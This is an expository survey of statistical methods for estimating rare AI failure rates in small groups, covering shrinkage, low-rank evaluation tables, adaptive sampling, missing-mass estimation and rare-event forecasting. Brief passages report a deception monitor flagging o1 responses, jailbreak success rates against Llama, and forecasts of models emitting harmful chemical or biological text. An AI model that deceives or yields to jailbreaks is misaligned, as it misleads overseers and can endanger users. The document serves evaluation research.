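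The lasso accepts some bias to reduce variance, so an interval based on variance alone would be too narrow. To build intervals, Herlihy and colleagues first use the lasso to select effects, then fit a second regression that penalises only the effects the lasso dropped. They measure the second regression's uncertainty by resampling its residuals, the gaps between fitted and observed values. The resulting intervals were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals from model-based metrics were narrower still but failed to contain the true value too often.

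To stabilise the variances, the method assumes that each group's variance is a common number divided by the group's size, which would cause trouble with rare harms. For unsafe medical advice in the running example, this assumption gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point for a group of 20, while the correct figure for the Swahili medical group is 4.9 points. A group of 20 with a true failure rate of 0.2% has at least one failure in 4% of samples, and a single failure would look almost five standard errors above average. The regression could therefore raise false alarms as well as hide real problems.

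### Does a bad group need its own explanation?

Herlihy and colleagues also use *goodness-of-fit tests* to check whether single labels explain the differences between groups. They fit one model with only each label's separate effect and another that adds interactions between labels, then use an F-test to see whether the extra terms reduce the squared error by more than chance would. Both models leave out the group deviations, because including them would fit the data perfectly and leave nothing to test.

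In the diabetes data, the tests found no differences between groups in false negatives. The researchers rightly don't treat this as proof of equal performance, because the samples were too small to tell.

Their second dataset shows how easily clustering can make an interaction appear. It contains 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers, transcribed by five commercial speech-recognition systems. Tests that treated the recordings as independent found an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. After the researchers averaged the recordings for each speaker, separate effects of race and gender explained the results well, and the evidence for an interaction disappeared. The regression also lowered the highest estimated error rate, which was for Black men, and raised the lowest, which was for white women.

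The tests can give wrong results even without clustering. In one of four artificial datasets, the outcome depended only on the average number of diagnoses in each group, yet the test showed a strong interaction between age and race.

### Tests on language models

After the diabetes and speech studies, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) ran a comparable test on a language model in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They had complete results for Microsoft's phi-4 on 9,324 questions of 34 types. They repeatedly sampled a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and estimated phi-4's accuracy on each type.

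Their starting point is the Fay–Herriot model, which survey statisticians use for small regions. It averages a group's own estimate with a regression prediction, and the group's own estimate gets the weight

σ² / (σ² + d)

where d is the sampling variance of the group's estimate and σ² is the variance of true rates around the regression. If d is four times σ², the group's own estimate gets a weight of one fifth.

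Kawano and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly. This measure can correct a group's estimate when the sample happens to contain unusually hard questions, and it can improve the regression prediction for the whole group.

| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 8.2 |
| Raw accuracy, corrected for the difficulty of the sampled questions | 7.4 |
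| Raw accuracy, shrunk towards a regression on difficulty | 6.7 |
| Corrected accuracy, shrunk towards the same regression | 6.1 |
| The same, with extra sharing between question types from one benchmark | 5.9 |

The drop from 8.2 to 5.9 points is about what doubling the sample would achieve. Shrinking towards a plain average, without any information on difficulty, barely improved on the raw accuracy. So most of the benefit came from relevant information about each group. A safety evaluator would need similar information, such as how earlier models handled the same Swahili prompts.

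In a second test, on user ratings of 68,371 chatbot responses, the intervals for the groups with the noisiest estimates narrowed from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale. Because these groups also had the lowest satisfaction, shrinking their estimates towards the overall average would make them look better than they were, unless the regression could account for their lower satisfaction.

The Fay–Herriot formula can understate rare harms. If a group has no failures, the usual estimate of its sampling variance d is zero, so the group's own estimate gets all the weight and its pooled rate stays at zero, even with only 20 prompts. With a prior mean of 1% and a strength of 20, the beta-binomial model instead gives a group with no failures in 20 prompts a rate of 0.5%. Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions are weakest in the smallest groups. They suggest that smoothing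 may be even more useful for rare outcomes, but both of their tests concern common ones.

*DEPART* (2026) applies a related regression to tables of models, benchmarks and languages, where many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial. It shrinks the estimates for these sparse cells and estimates how much of the variation comes from the language itself and how much from its interactions with particular models and benchmarks. The second share helps in deciding whether to pool, because a language's results elsewhere are a poor guide to any one cell if interactions account for much of the variation.

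### Do evaluation data have low rank?

There is good evidence that some evaluation tables have low rank, but it mostly concerns average scores across many models and reveals little about the rare failures of one model.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23.3% of the table. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, using two factors gave the smallest error. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation among models in parts of the table with no gaps. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because those parts were small. One had seven models and ten benchmarks, so it could have at most six factors once each benchmark's average was subtracted.

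The first factor is general capability, and every benchmark score rises with it. The benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five least closely related to it. This suggests that capability scores predict safety less well than they predict most other benchmark results, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

The main method's median prediction error was 4.6 points. This is impressive for deciding whether an expensive benchmark is worth running, but it is almost as large as the gap between a failure rate of 0.2% and one of 5%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running because it can reveal where a model fails.

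The structure is more complicated at the level of single prompts. In *CollabEval*, Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) report that 16 or fewer components explained over half of the variation in tables of models by prompts for five benchmarks, including one on translation into 55 languages. They call this low rank, which is fair for tables with many prompts, but the structure is much less simple than one in which two factors explain 90% of the variation.

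*CollabEval* uses the low-rank pattern more cautiously than most methods. It predicts a new model's score on every prompt from older models' results, then estimates the new model's average as

average score on tested prompts − (average prediction for tested prompts − average prediction for all prompts)

Suppose a model fails on 10% of the tested prompts. If the predicted failure rate is 6% for those prompts and 4% for the full set, the tested prompts were harder than usual, and subtracting the 2-point difference lowers the estimate to 8%. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, and in large samples the intervals remain valid even if the table doesn't have low rank. In the experiments, the intervals were on average over 20% narrower than ordinary ones when the new model had answered only a small share of the prompts.

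This would be a safer way to borrow data for Swahili medical prompts than shrinkage, because the group's own results correct the predictions. But even with a large pool of untested prompts, a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and outcomes reduces the standard error by only 20%, from 4.9 points to 3.9 for a group of 20. The intervals also rely on the bell-curve approximation, which doesn't work when a group has one failure or none.

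*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh et al., 2026) adds a third axis for the rater, which can be a person or one of several automated judges. The method learns low-rank patterns for models and prompts from plentiful automated ratings, then uses a small set of human labels to estimate how people weigh those patterns. It recovered rankings of models within prompt categories with as little as 10% of the human annotations.

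The first step is the weak point for safety testing, because the human labels only reweight patterns that the automated judges have already produced. If every judge accepts harmful answers that begin with a warning, as the judge in the joint multilingual exercise often did, there may be no pattern for the human labels to reweight. The standard intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the learned patterns, but Maia Polo and colleagues offer a bootstrap that includes it.

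In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) analyzed 81,150 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes covered 30 models in 10 categories, such as mathematics and creative writing. Three components explained about 95% of the table of scores. To check their intervals, they repeatedly drew 20% of the votes and compared the resulting intervals with scores estimated separately for each category from all the votes.

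For Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score, the low-rank intervals contained the reference value 93% of the time and were about 40% narrower than those from separate estimates. Part of that difference arose because the separate intervals were wider than necessary. The low-rank estimates varied only about 24% less from sample to sample than the separate ones.

The theory behind these intervals assumes that no single model or category dominates a pattern and that every type of comparison has a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. The largest Arena category had about seven times as many votes as the smallest, while in the running example English general prompts outnumber Swahili medical prompts by 180 to 1.

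### When is pooling justified?

The best argument for pooling is that raw rates in small groups often produce misleading rankings. In the earlier table of 80 groups that all had a true rate of 5%, strong shrinkage would pull the highest observed rate back to nearly 5%, so the developer wouldn't chase a problem that doesn't exist. The diabetes and phi-4 tests confirm that pooling reduces average error when outcomes are common.

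But average error is a poor guide to the worst group, and so is average coverage, which Herlihy and colleagues and Kawano and colleagues measured. A method with 95% average coverage across 80 groups can miss the same four every time, and the average won't show whether the Swahili medical group is one of them.

Missing a problem is also worse than running an unnecessary follow-up test, because a missed problem can leave people with dangerous advice, while an extra test uses some prompts and labelling. Pooling therefore makes sense for estimating totals or describing the general pattern, but a pooled estimate alone isn't enough to rule out a problem in a small group.

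### Checks on a pooled table

The simplest safeguard is to print the raw count beside every pooled estimate, along with the weight on the group's own data. "1.3%, interval 0.7% to 2.0%" looks reassuring on its own, but adding "3 failures in 20 prompts, own weight 2%" shows that almost all of the estimate comes from other groups. It also helps to show the result at more than one prior strength. If the estimate moves from 8% to 1.3%, the data alone don't determine the failure rate.

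With eight categories and ten languages, an F-test for all interactions covers 63 extra terms, so it can easily miss one bad group. An evaluator can also test each group separately.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a toolbox for medical imaging that compares each subgroup with people who differ from it on every attribute. For Swahili medical prompts, the comparison would be with non-medical prompts in other languages. The toolbox shuffles the outputs between the two sets many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer than that number, and so on.

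A significant result from this comparison could mean that the model is bad at Swahili in general, so it doesn't establish an interaction. The evaluator still has to compare the group's failure rate with the rate predicted from the separate effects of Swahili and medical prompts. The toolbox also lets users set a minimum group size, and setting it too high would remove the Swahili medical group before any test.

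A nonsignificant result does not justify pooling. If the separate effects predict a failure rate of 1%, the probability of three or more failures in 20 is 0.10%. With 80 groups, the first Holm–Bonferroni threshold is 0.06%, so a group with three failures narrowly misses significance even though its observed rate is 15 times the prediction.

The evaluator can also remove a group, fit the model to the others and check whether it predicts the missing count. With a prior mean of 1%, only 0.13% of groups should have three or more failures in 20 prompts if the prior strength is 1,000, compared with 1.6% if it is 20. Several such groups in one table would be good evidence that the stronger prior is wrong.

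Kawano and colleagues developed a more formal version for choosing between methods. They divide each group's labels into parts, predict each part from the rest, and subtract the error due to noise in the held-out labels. Without this correction, cross-validation made the chosen method's error look several times larger than it was. In their worked example with the chatbot ratings, the corrected score ranked seven methods in the correct order.

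That score is an average over groups, which the chatbot test weighted by traffic. With such weights, the Swahili medical group would contribute 0.1% of the score. Splitting the group's 20 prompts into five parts would also leave only four prompts in each, and each part would have an 81% chance of containing no failures even if the true failure rate were 5%. For a group this small, holding out all 20 prompts at once and separately reporting the difference between the predicted and actual failure counts is better.

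## Can more or better-placed samples settle the rare cells?

Better-placed samples can fairly easily pin down the failure rate in the Swahili medical cell, because the log simply has too few of those prompts. About one in twenty Swahili medical prompts fails, so estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes 1,900 of them. A random log would contain that many only after about 1.9 million outputs. Better placement does little for harms that appear once in many thousands of attempts, and the methods that help more mostly rely on assumptions about failures nobody has seen.

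### Where to put 20,000 prompts

Suppose the evaluator gives each of the 80 prompt groups 250 prompts. The standard error for Swahili medical prompts falls from 4.9 percentage points to 1.4, but the overall failure rate becomes less precise. The overall rate weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic, w, so its variance is the sum over all groups of

w² × q(1 − q) / m

If every group failed 1% of the time, the standard error of the overall rate would rise from 0.07 to about 0.16 percentage points. More than half of the new variance comes from the English general group, which makes up 18% of the traffic but gets 250 prompts instead of 3,600.

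The best allocation depends on which error the evaluator wants to control. Adding one prompt to a group lowers the variance above by about w²q(1 − q)/m². The allocation that minimises the overall error makes this reduction equal in every group, because otherwise moving a prompt to a group with a larger reduction would lower the error further. Therefore, m is proportional to w × √(q(1 − q)).

To give every group the same absolute error, q(1 − q)/m has to be the same everywhere, so m is proportional to q(1 − q). To give every group the same relative error, (1 − q)/(qm) has to be the same, so m is proportional to (1 − q)/q.

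The table applies these rules to unsafe medical advice in the running example, where the failure rate is 5% for Swahili medical prompts and about 0.195% for the other 79 groups. Errors are standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation | Swahili medical prompts | English general prompts | Error, Swahili medical rate | Error, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By traffic | 20 | 3,600 | 4.9 | 0.032 |
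| Smallest overall error | 98 | 3,586 | 2.2 | 0.031 |
| Equal quotas | 250 | 250 | 1.4 | 0.069 |
| Equal absolute errors | 4,717 | 193 | 0.3 | 0.078 |
| Equal relative errors | 9 | 253 | 7.1 | 0.069 |

Equalising absolute errors gives the Swahili medical group almost a quarter of all the prompts. Equalising relative errors gives it nine prompts, fewer than any other group, because its failures are frequent and take few prompts to find. That allocation leaves every group with a relative error of 142%. Reducing that error to 10% in all 80 groups would take about four million prompts.

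A compromise would suit a safety evaluator better than any of these allocations. Using 1,000 Swahili medical prompts and allocating the other 19,000 in proportion to traffic reduces the group's error to 0.7 points and raises the overall error by only about 1%. The overall error rises so little because a group with 0.1% of the traffic barely affects the overall rate.

Kartik, Sood and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Distributions* about a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Los Angeles County. Pacific Islanders made up about 0.3% of the population. Equalising the absolute errors of all ethnic groups would have required testing so many Pacific Islanders that the estimate for the whole county would have become less accurate. When the researchers set targets for both the group errors and the county-wide error, the best allocation still tested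 substantially more Pacific Islanders than the survey had.

### Learning where to sample

Apart from traffic shares and equal quotas, these allocations depend on the failure rates, which are what the evaluator is trying to find out. An adaptive design starts with a few prompts in each group and uses the results to decide where the next ones go. Shekhar, Javidi and Ghavamzadeh (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Multiple Probability Distributions*, study designs that keep the largest expected error in any group as small as possible. One of their error measures is the sum of squared errors over a group's outcomes. If the only outcomes are failure and no failure, its expected value is 2q(1 − q)/m, so the ideal allocation is the one that equalises absolute errors. Their benchmark is an *oracle* that knows the true rates and uses this allocation from the start. (It has nothing to do with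 the oracle scaling for low-rank tables.)

The obvious adaptive rule, called *greedy*, puts the observed rates into the formula and samples the group with the largest estimated error. This rule can fail badly when harms are rare. Suppose the evaluator begins with 20 prompts in each of the 80 groups. The Swahili medical group has no failures in 36% of such samples. Its estimated variance is then zero, so the greedy rule never samples it again as long as any other group has had a failure. On average, about three of the other groups will have had one by chance. Those groups would receive all the remaining 18,400 prompts, and the estimate for Swahili medical prompts would stay at 0%.

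One safeguard is forced exploration, which requires at least √t prompts in every group after t prompts in total. At 20,000 prompts, each group gets at least 141. That is almost certainly enough to find a failure in a group with a 5% failure rate, but meeting this minimum takes more than half of the budget.

Shekhar and colleagues prefer an *optimistic* rule:

1. Sample every group once.
2. Calculate an upper confidence limit for each group's variance.
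3. Divide each limit by the number of prompts the group has had so far.
4. Take the next prompt from the group with the largest result, then return to step 2.

The term "optimistic" comes from research on slot-machine problems, where high values are desirable. Here it means assuming that a poorly sampled group is as variable as the data allow. After 20 prompts with no failures, the 95% Bayesian interval for the failure rate q still extends to 16.1%, so the variance q(1 − q) could be as high as 0.135. This upper limit keeps the group eligible for more prompts, and it falls only as those prompts are added.

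Shekhar and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the largest expected error under the adaptive rule minus the largest expected error under the oracle. For squared error, they prove that the regret shrinks like 1/n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. The oracle's own error shrinks more slowly, like 1/n, so the extra error from not knowing the rates becomes negligible by comparison as n grows. They also prove that for any adaptive rule, there are cases where its sample sizes differ from the oracle's by at least about √n prompts.

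In simulations with two groups, ten outcomes and 5,000 samples, the optimistic rule had clearly lower squared and absolute error than the greedy rule and forced exploration when the two groups needed very different sample sizes. When the groups were more alike, all three rules performed similarly, though the greedy rule and forced exploration were more erratic.

These guarantees are of little use at the scale of the running example. The regret theorem's sample-size condition would require more than 30 billion prompts. The published confidence limits are also so wide that sampling error outweighs the differences between groups. With 20,000 prompts, the optimistic rule would give the Swahili medical group about 257, close to the average of 250 per group and far below the 4,717 that the oracle would give it.

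Kartik and colleagues found the same problem in a smaller test on two groups with failure rates of 1% and 30%. The true variances differ by a factor of 21, but the ratio of the published limits was still close to one after all 2,500 samples. Their Bayesian version starts from a uniform prior and takes its limits from each rate's posterior distribution. These limits were noticeably tighter, and the sample sizes came closer to the oracle's. They prove that its regret shrinks at the same rate, although the guarantee is for an average over a small region around the true failure rates.

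Adaptive rules can also target relative error. Shekhar and colleagues do this with the *separation distance*, the largest fraction by which any estimated share falls short of the true one. But their rule gives a group top priority until it has shown enough failures for a reliable limit. In the running example, each group would need more than a thousand failures, and the whole log has about 40 cases of unsafe medical advice. Every group would stay tied for top priority, so the rule could not choose between them.

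For a table of this size, an evaluator could give every group the same number of prompts, then run a second round on the groups that look worst or are suspect for other reasons. This would probably work about as well as a formal adaptive rule. Any design that favours groups with failures also produces raw rates that are slightly too low on average. Groups whose early failure counts are high by chance get more prompts, which correct the error, while groups whose counts are low by chance get fewer, so their errors are corrected less.

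### What the sample never showed

Some cells will stay empty whatever the allocation. In an average log of 20,000 outputs from the running example, about 290 of the 400 harm cells contain nothing. The *missing mass* is the total share of outputs that belong to cells or categories the sample has not yet shown. The *Good–Turing estimator* is the standard way to estimate it:

estimated missing mass = number of categories seen exactly once / n

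Suppose an evaluator sorts 100 unsafe medical answers by the mistake they contain and finds 60 wrong doses, 25 missed emergencies, 9 dangerous drug combinations, and 6 other mistakes that each appear only once. The estimate is 6/100, so about 6% of future unsafe answers should contain a new kind of mistake.

This works because, if we hide each answer in turn, its mistake is missing from the other 99 only when it is one of the six that occurred once. So 6% of the hidden answers would have been new. The expected value of the estimate from n answers is the sum of P(1 − P)^(n−1) over all categories, which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 answers.

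In the running log, about 68 harm cells contain exactly one output. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of all outputs that fall in harm cells not yet seen is therefore about 0.34%, with a relative standard error of about 15%. Failures of every kind make up only 1% of outputs, so about a third of the model's failures belong to cells where the log shows none.

The estimate gives only a total, so the evaluator still doesn't know which empty cells are dangerous. Dividing the total equally among the 290 empty cells gives each one 0.23 expected outputs. If the Swahili medical cell is empty, that figure is about four times too low for it, but closer than the product estimate.

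### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Good–Turing works well in this log because many cells contain exactly one output. But *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can guarantee, given enough data, an estimate of the missing mass within a small relative error for every distribution. For some fixed positive number ε and an infinite sequence of increasing sample sizes, every estimator has a distribution on which its relative error exceeds ε, with probability above ε, at all of those sizes.

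The proof uses an infinite list of categories arranged in levels with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From the second level on, each level contains two categories, one with a quarter of the level's share and one with three quarters, but the evaluator doesn't know which is which.

Suppose the sample contains every category before some level, only one of the two categories at that level, and none from later levels. The later levels together have the same share as this one, so the missing mass is 1.75 times this level's share if the unseen category is the large one, and 1.25 times if it is the small one. The sample looks identical in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least a sixth of the true value in one of them. As the sample grows, the same situation arises at later levels, and its probability never falls below 0.0002.

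The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that estimates of missing mass are usually bad. The value of ε in the proof is only 0.0001, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no serious attempt to improve it. Several kinds of estimation also remain possible:

- Good–Turing can still achieve a small absolute error.
- It also achieves a small relative error for distributions where the expected number of categories seen exactly once keeps growing with the sample. This is typical of distributions with a long tail of rare categories, such as words in a language.
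- If the evaluator knows the distribution's formula apart from one number, estimating that number can be enough. Mossel and Ohannessian prove this for distributions in which each category's share is a fixed fraction of the previous one.

The theorem also requires infinitely many possible categories. A table with 480 cells is finite, so every cell with nonzero probability will appear given enough outputs. For cells, the more relevant obstacle is the one shown earlier, that two tables can differ and still nearly always produce the same log. The theorem applies better to kinds of failure, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might give bad advice.

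Mossel and Ohannessian extend the result to the probability that the next measurement will exceed every earlier one. Without an assumption about the shape of the tail, no method can estimate this probability reliably in relative terms. This matters for anyone predicting a model's worst behaviour in deployment from a smaller test.

### Forecasting from prompts that nearly fail

Direct counting is still common for rare failures, and large samples can make it work. OpenAI's testers ran a deception monitor on the o1 model's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and it flagged 0.17% of them, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). That is about 170 cases, enough for a relative standard error of 8%. The same test would most likely find no cases of a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses.

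A test that finds no failures tells the evaluator more if it also measures how close each prompt came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. One prompt might produce a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and another once in a million, but both will probably look safe if the evaluator runs each once.

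The forecast first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. The key assumption is that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maximums, shows that many distributions have tails of this shape. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in deployment.

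Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities p of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1%. At these two thresholds, −log p is 6.9 and 4.6, so it falls by a third when prompts are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the elicitation probability is about 5% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

In the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models, two of them base models without safety training, were to produce one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts for the worst request were that close 72% of the time across all sample sizes.

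A factor of ten is wide, but it is still enough to distinguish a remote risk from a likely one. The misses are more worrying, because the average error across worst-request forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, so concentrating on the tail helped.

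Jones and colleagues used one specific sentence because they could calculate its probability directly from the model. A real evaluation has to count every harmful answer, however the model words it, and that requires repeated sampling. In a smaller test that sampled 100 to 500 outputs per request, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

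The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all requests. This chance can be high even if no single request is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%.

The method doesn't suit the 20 Swahili medical prompts in the running log. The ten highest scores would be half of the sample, which isn't a tail. The evaluator would need at least a few hundred prompts, and with that many could estimate a 5% failure rate just by counting failures.

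### Making failures more common at a fixed prompt

Two methods published in 2026 reduce the number of outputs needed to estimate the failure rate of a single prompt. One puts more effort into answers that seem to be going wrong, and the other changes the model until it fails often.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at several points while it writes. They sort the unfinished answers into bins by how likely they seem to end in harm, then copy or discard answers so that each bin holds about the same number. Each answer has a weight, and the weights are adjusted so that copying and discarding don't change a bin's total.

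For example, suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and four of them look risky. After resampling, there are 50 ordinary answers with a weight of 0.0192 each and 50 risky ones with a weight of 0.0008 each. If five of the risky answers turn out to be harmful and no ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. Without resampling, the smallest estimate above zero from 100 answers would be 1%.

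The estimate is unbiased whichever bins the evaluator chooses, because resampling preserves the weights on average and all the text still comes from the original model. But bad bins can make the method much less efficient than ordinary sampling. Liu and colleagues tested it on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best bins used the model's internal activity early in the story and a toxicity score later, and they made the method about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With the toxicity score alone, it was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and with random bins it was less than a fifth as efficient.

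Even the best version was unreliable in a single run. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the average estimate was within about 4% of the reference value, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than that average. The gains on larger models were uneven. For a jailbreaking prompt about disinformation that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 2.6% of the time, five runs varied about as much as ordinary samples of the same size would.

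The method can also reuse old outputs when the definition of harm changes. After Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for a different prompt, the best versions of their method estimated the new rate to within about 2% on average. Two other methods, which had steered the model towards the original kind of harm, were off by about 60%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* relies on a stronger assumption and saves more labelling. It applies to a failure that fine-tuning has made rare, and it needs access to the model before and after fine-tuning. At every word, Reichherzer and colleagues compare the two models' probabilities and push the original model further away from the fine-tuned one:

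log p(α) = log p(original) + α × [log p(original) − log p(fine-tuned)] − constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, an α of 0 gives the original, and positive values move past the original, further from the fine-tuned model.

In the paper's opening example, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret passwords in Python. Fine-tuning had taught it to use a function that always takes the same time, but it occasionally wrote an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Counting these failures directly took hundreds of thousands of outputs. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 outputs, or 12%.

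The 12% must still be converted back to the real rate. To do this, the researchers assume that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with α. They choose a starting value of α without any labels, by measuring how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the original's, and then label one batch of outputs at that value. For each failed output, they use the token probabilities to calculate how quickly it becomes more likely as α increases, and they average this over the failures to estimate the slope of the line.

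The result is sensitive to this slope. In the password example, the fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. An invented slope of 1.5 would give a failure rate of 0.12 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000, while a slope of 1.7 would give about 1 in 100,000.

Despite this, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, some of which were below 1 in 10,000. That is good accuracy for about 1,000 labelled outputs per batch. The largest misses came from longer pieces of code, where one estimate was five times the counted rate and another was an eighth of it.

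As a check, Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures by how likely each one was under the fine-tuned model. This method doesn't assume a straight line, but it misses failures that the amplified model rarely produces. In one case the amplified model produced none of the fine-tuned model's failures, and the reweighted estimate was almost 80 times too low. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious when the two estimates disagree, although agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

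All of these tests used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method may not transfer to unsafe medical advice in Swahili. If the model gives bad advice because it knows little Swahili, fine-tuning may never have suppressed the failure, so reversing the fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily amplify it.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

The usual scores for comparing these methods work badly for rare events. Squared error barely penalises an estimate of zero when the true rate is one in a million. Scores based on the logarithm of the estimate penalise that estimate infinitely, so a single zero makes a method impossible to rank.

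Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−a) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent a controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. To compare events of different rarity, the loss is multiplied by q^(a − 2), so that the same relative error gives about the same loss for all of them.

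If a is 1.5 and ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have a loss of about 3. If a is 2, the overestimate has a loss of 1.4 and the underestimate has a loss of 6.7. The score is also *proper*, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting an honest estimate.

Which method works best can depend on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu estimated the probability that small language models would choose a particular next word, for words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones and searches the model's internal activity for each step. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized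 much more heavily, an older method did better because it tends to overestimate.

For a serious harm, a heavier penalty for underestimates seems right, but evaluators should choose the penalty before they see which method it favours. The ranking of the methods may not carry over to modern models, since the largest model tested had only four layers. Calculating the score requires the true probability, so evaluators can use it to help select a method on a benchmark but not to check whether a new estimate is correct.

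### When the prompts themselves are missing

Rare-event methods would suit the English general prompts in the running example, where prompts are plentiful and a harm might appear once in 3,600 attempts. Like repeated outputs, they don't address the shortage of Swahili medical prompts. If one in ten such prompts fails half the time and the others never do, even knowing the exact failure rate of each of the 20 prompts in the log would leave a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for the whole group.

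The methods also can't estimate the failure rate for a category that nobody tested. The Cantonese part of the joint exercise had no jailbreaking prompts, so there was nothing to amplify or resample. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, but they point out that real attackers adapt to the model.

Filling a quota with unrepresentative prompts can make an estimate more misleading. Suppose an evaluator machine-translates 1,900 English medical questions into Swahili, and the model fails on 2% of them but on 5% of the questions Swahili speakers really ask. The 95% interval from the translated questions would run from about 1.4% to 2.6%. This is much narrower than the interval from 20 real prompts would be, but it excludes the true rate.
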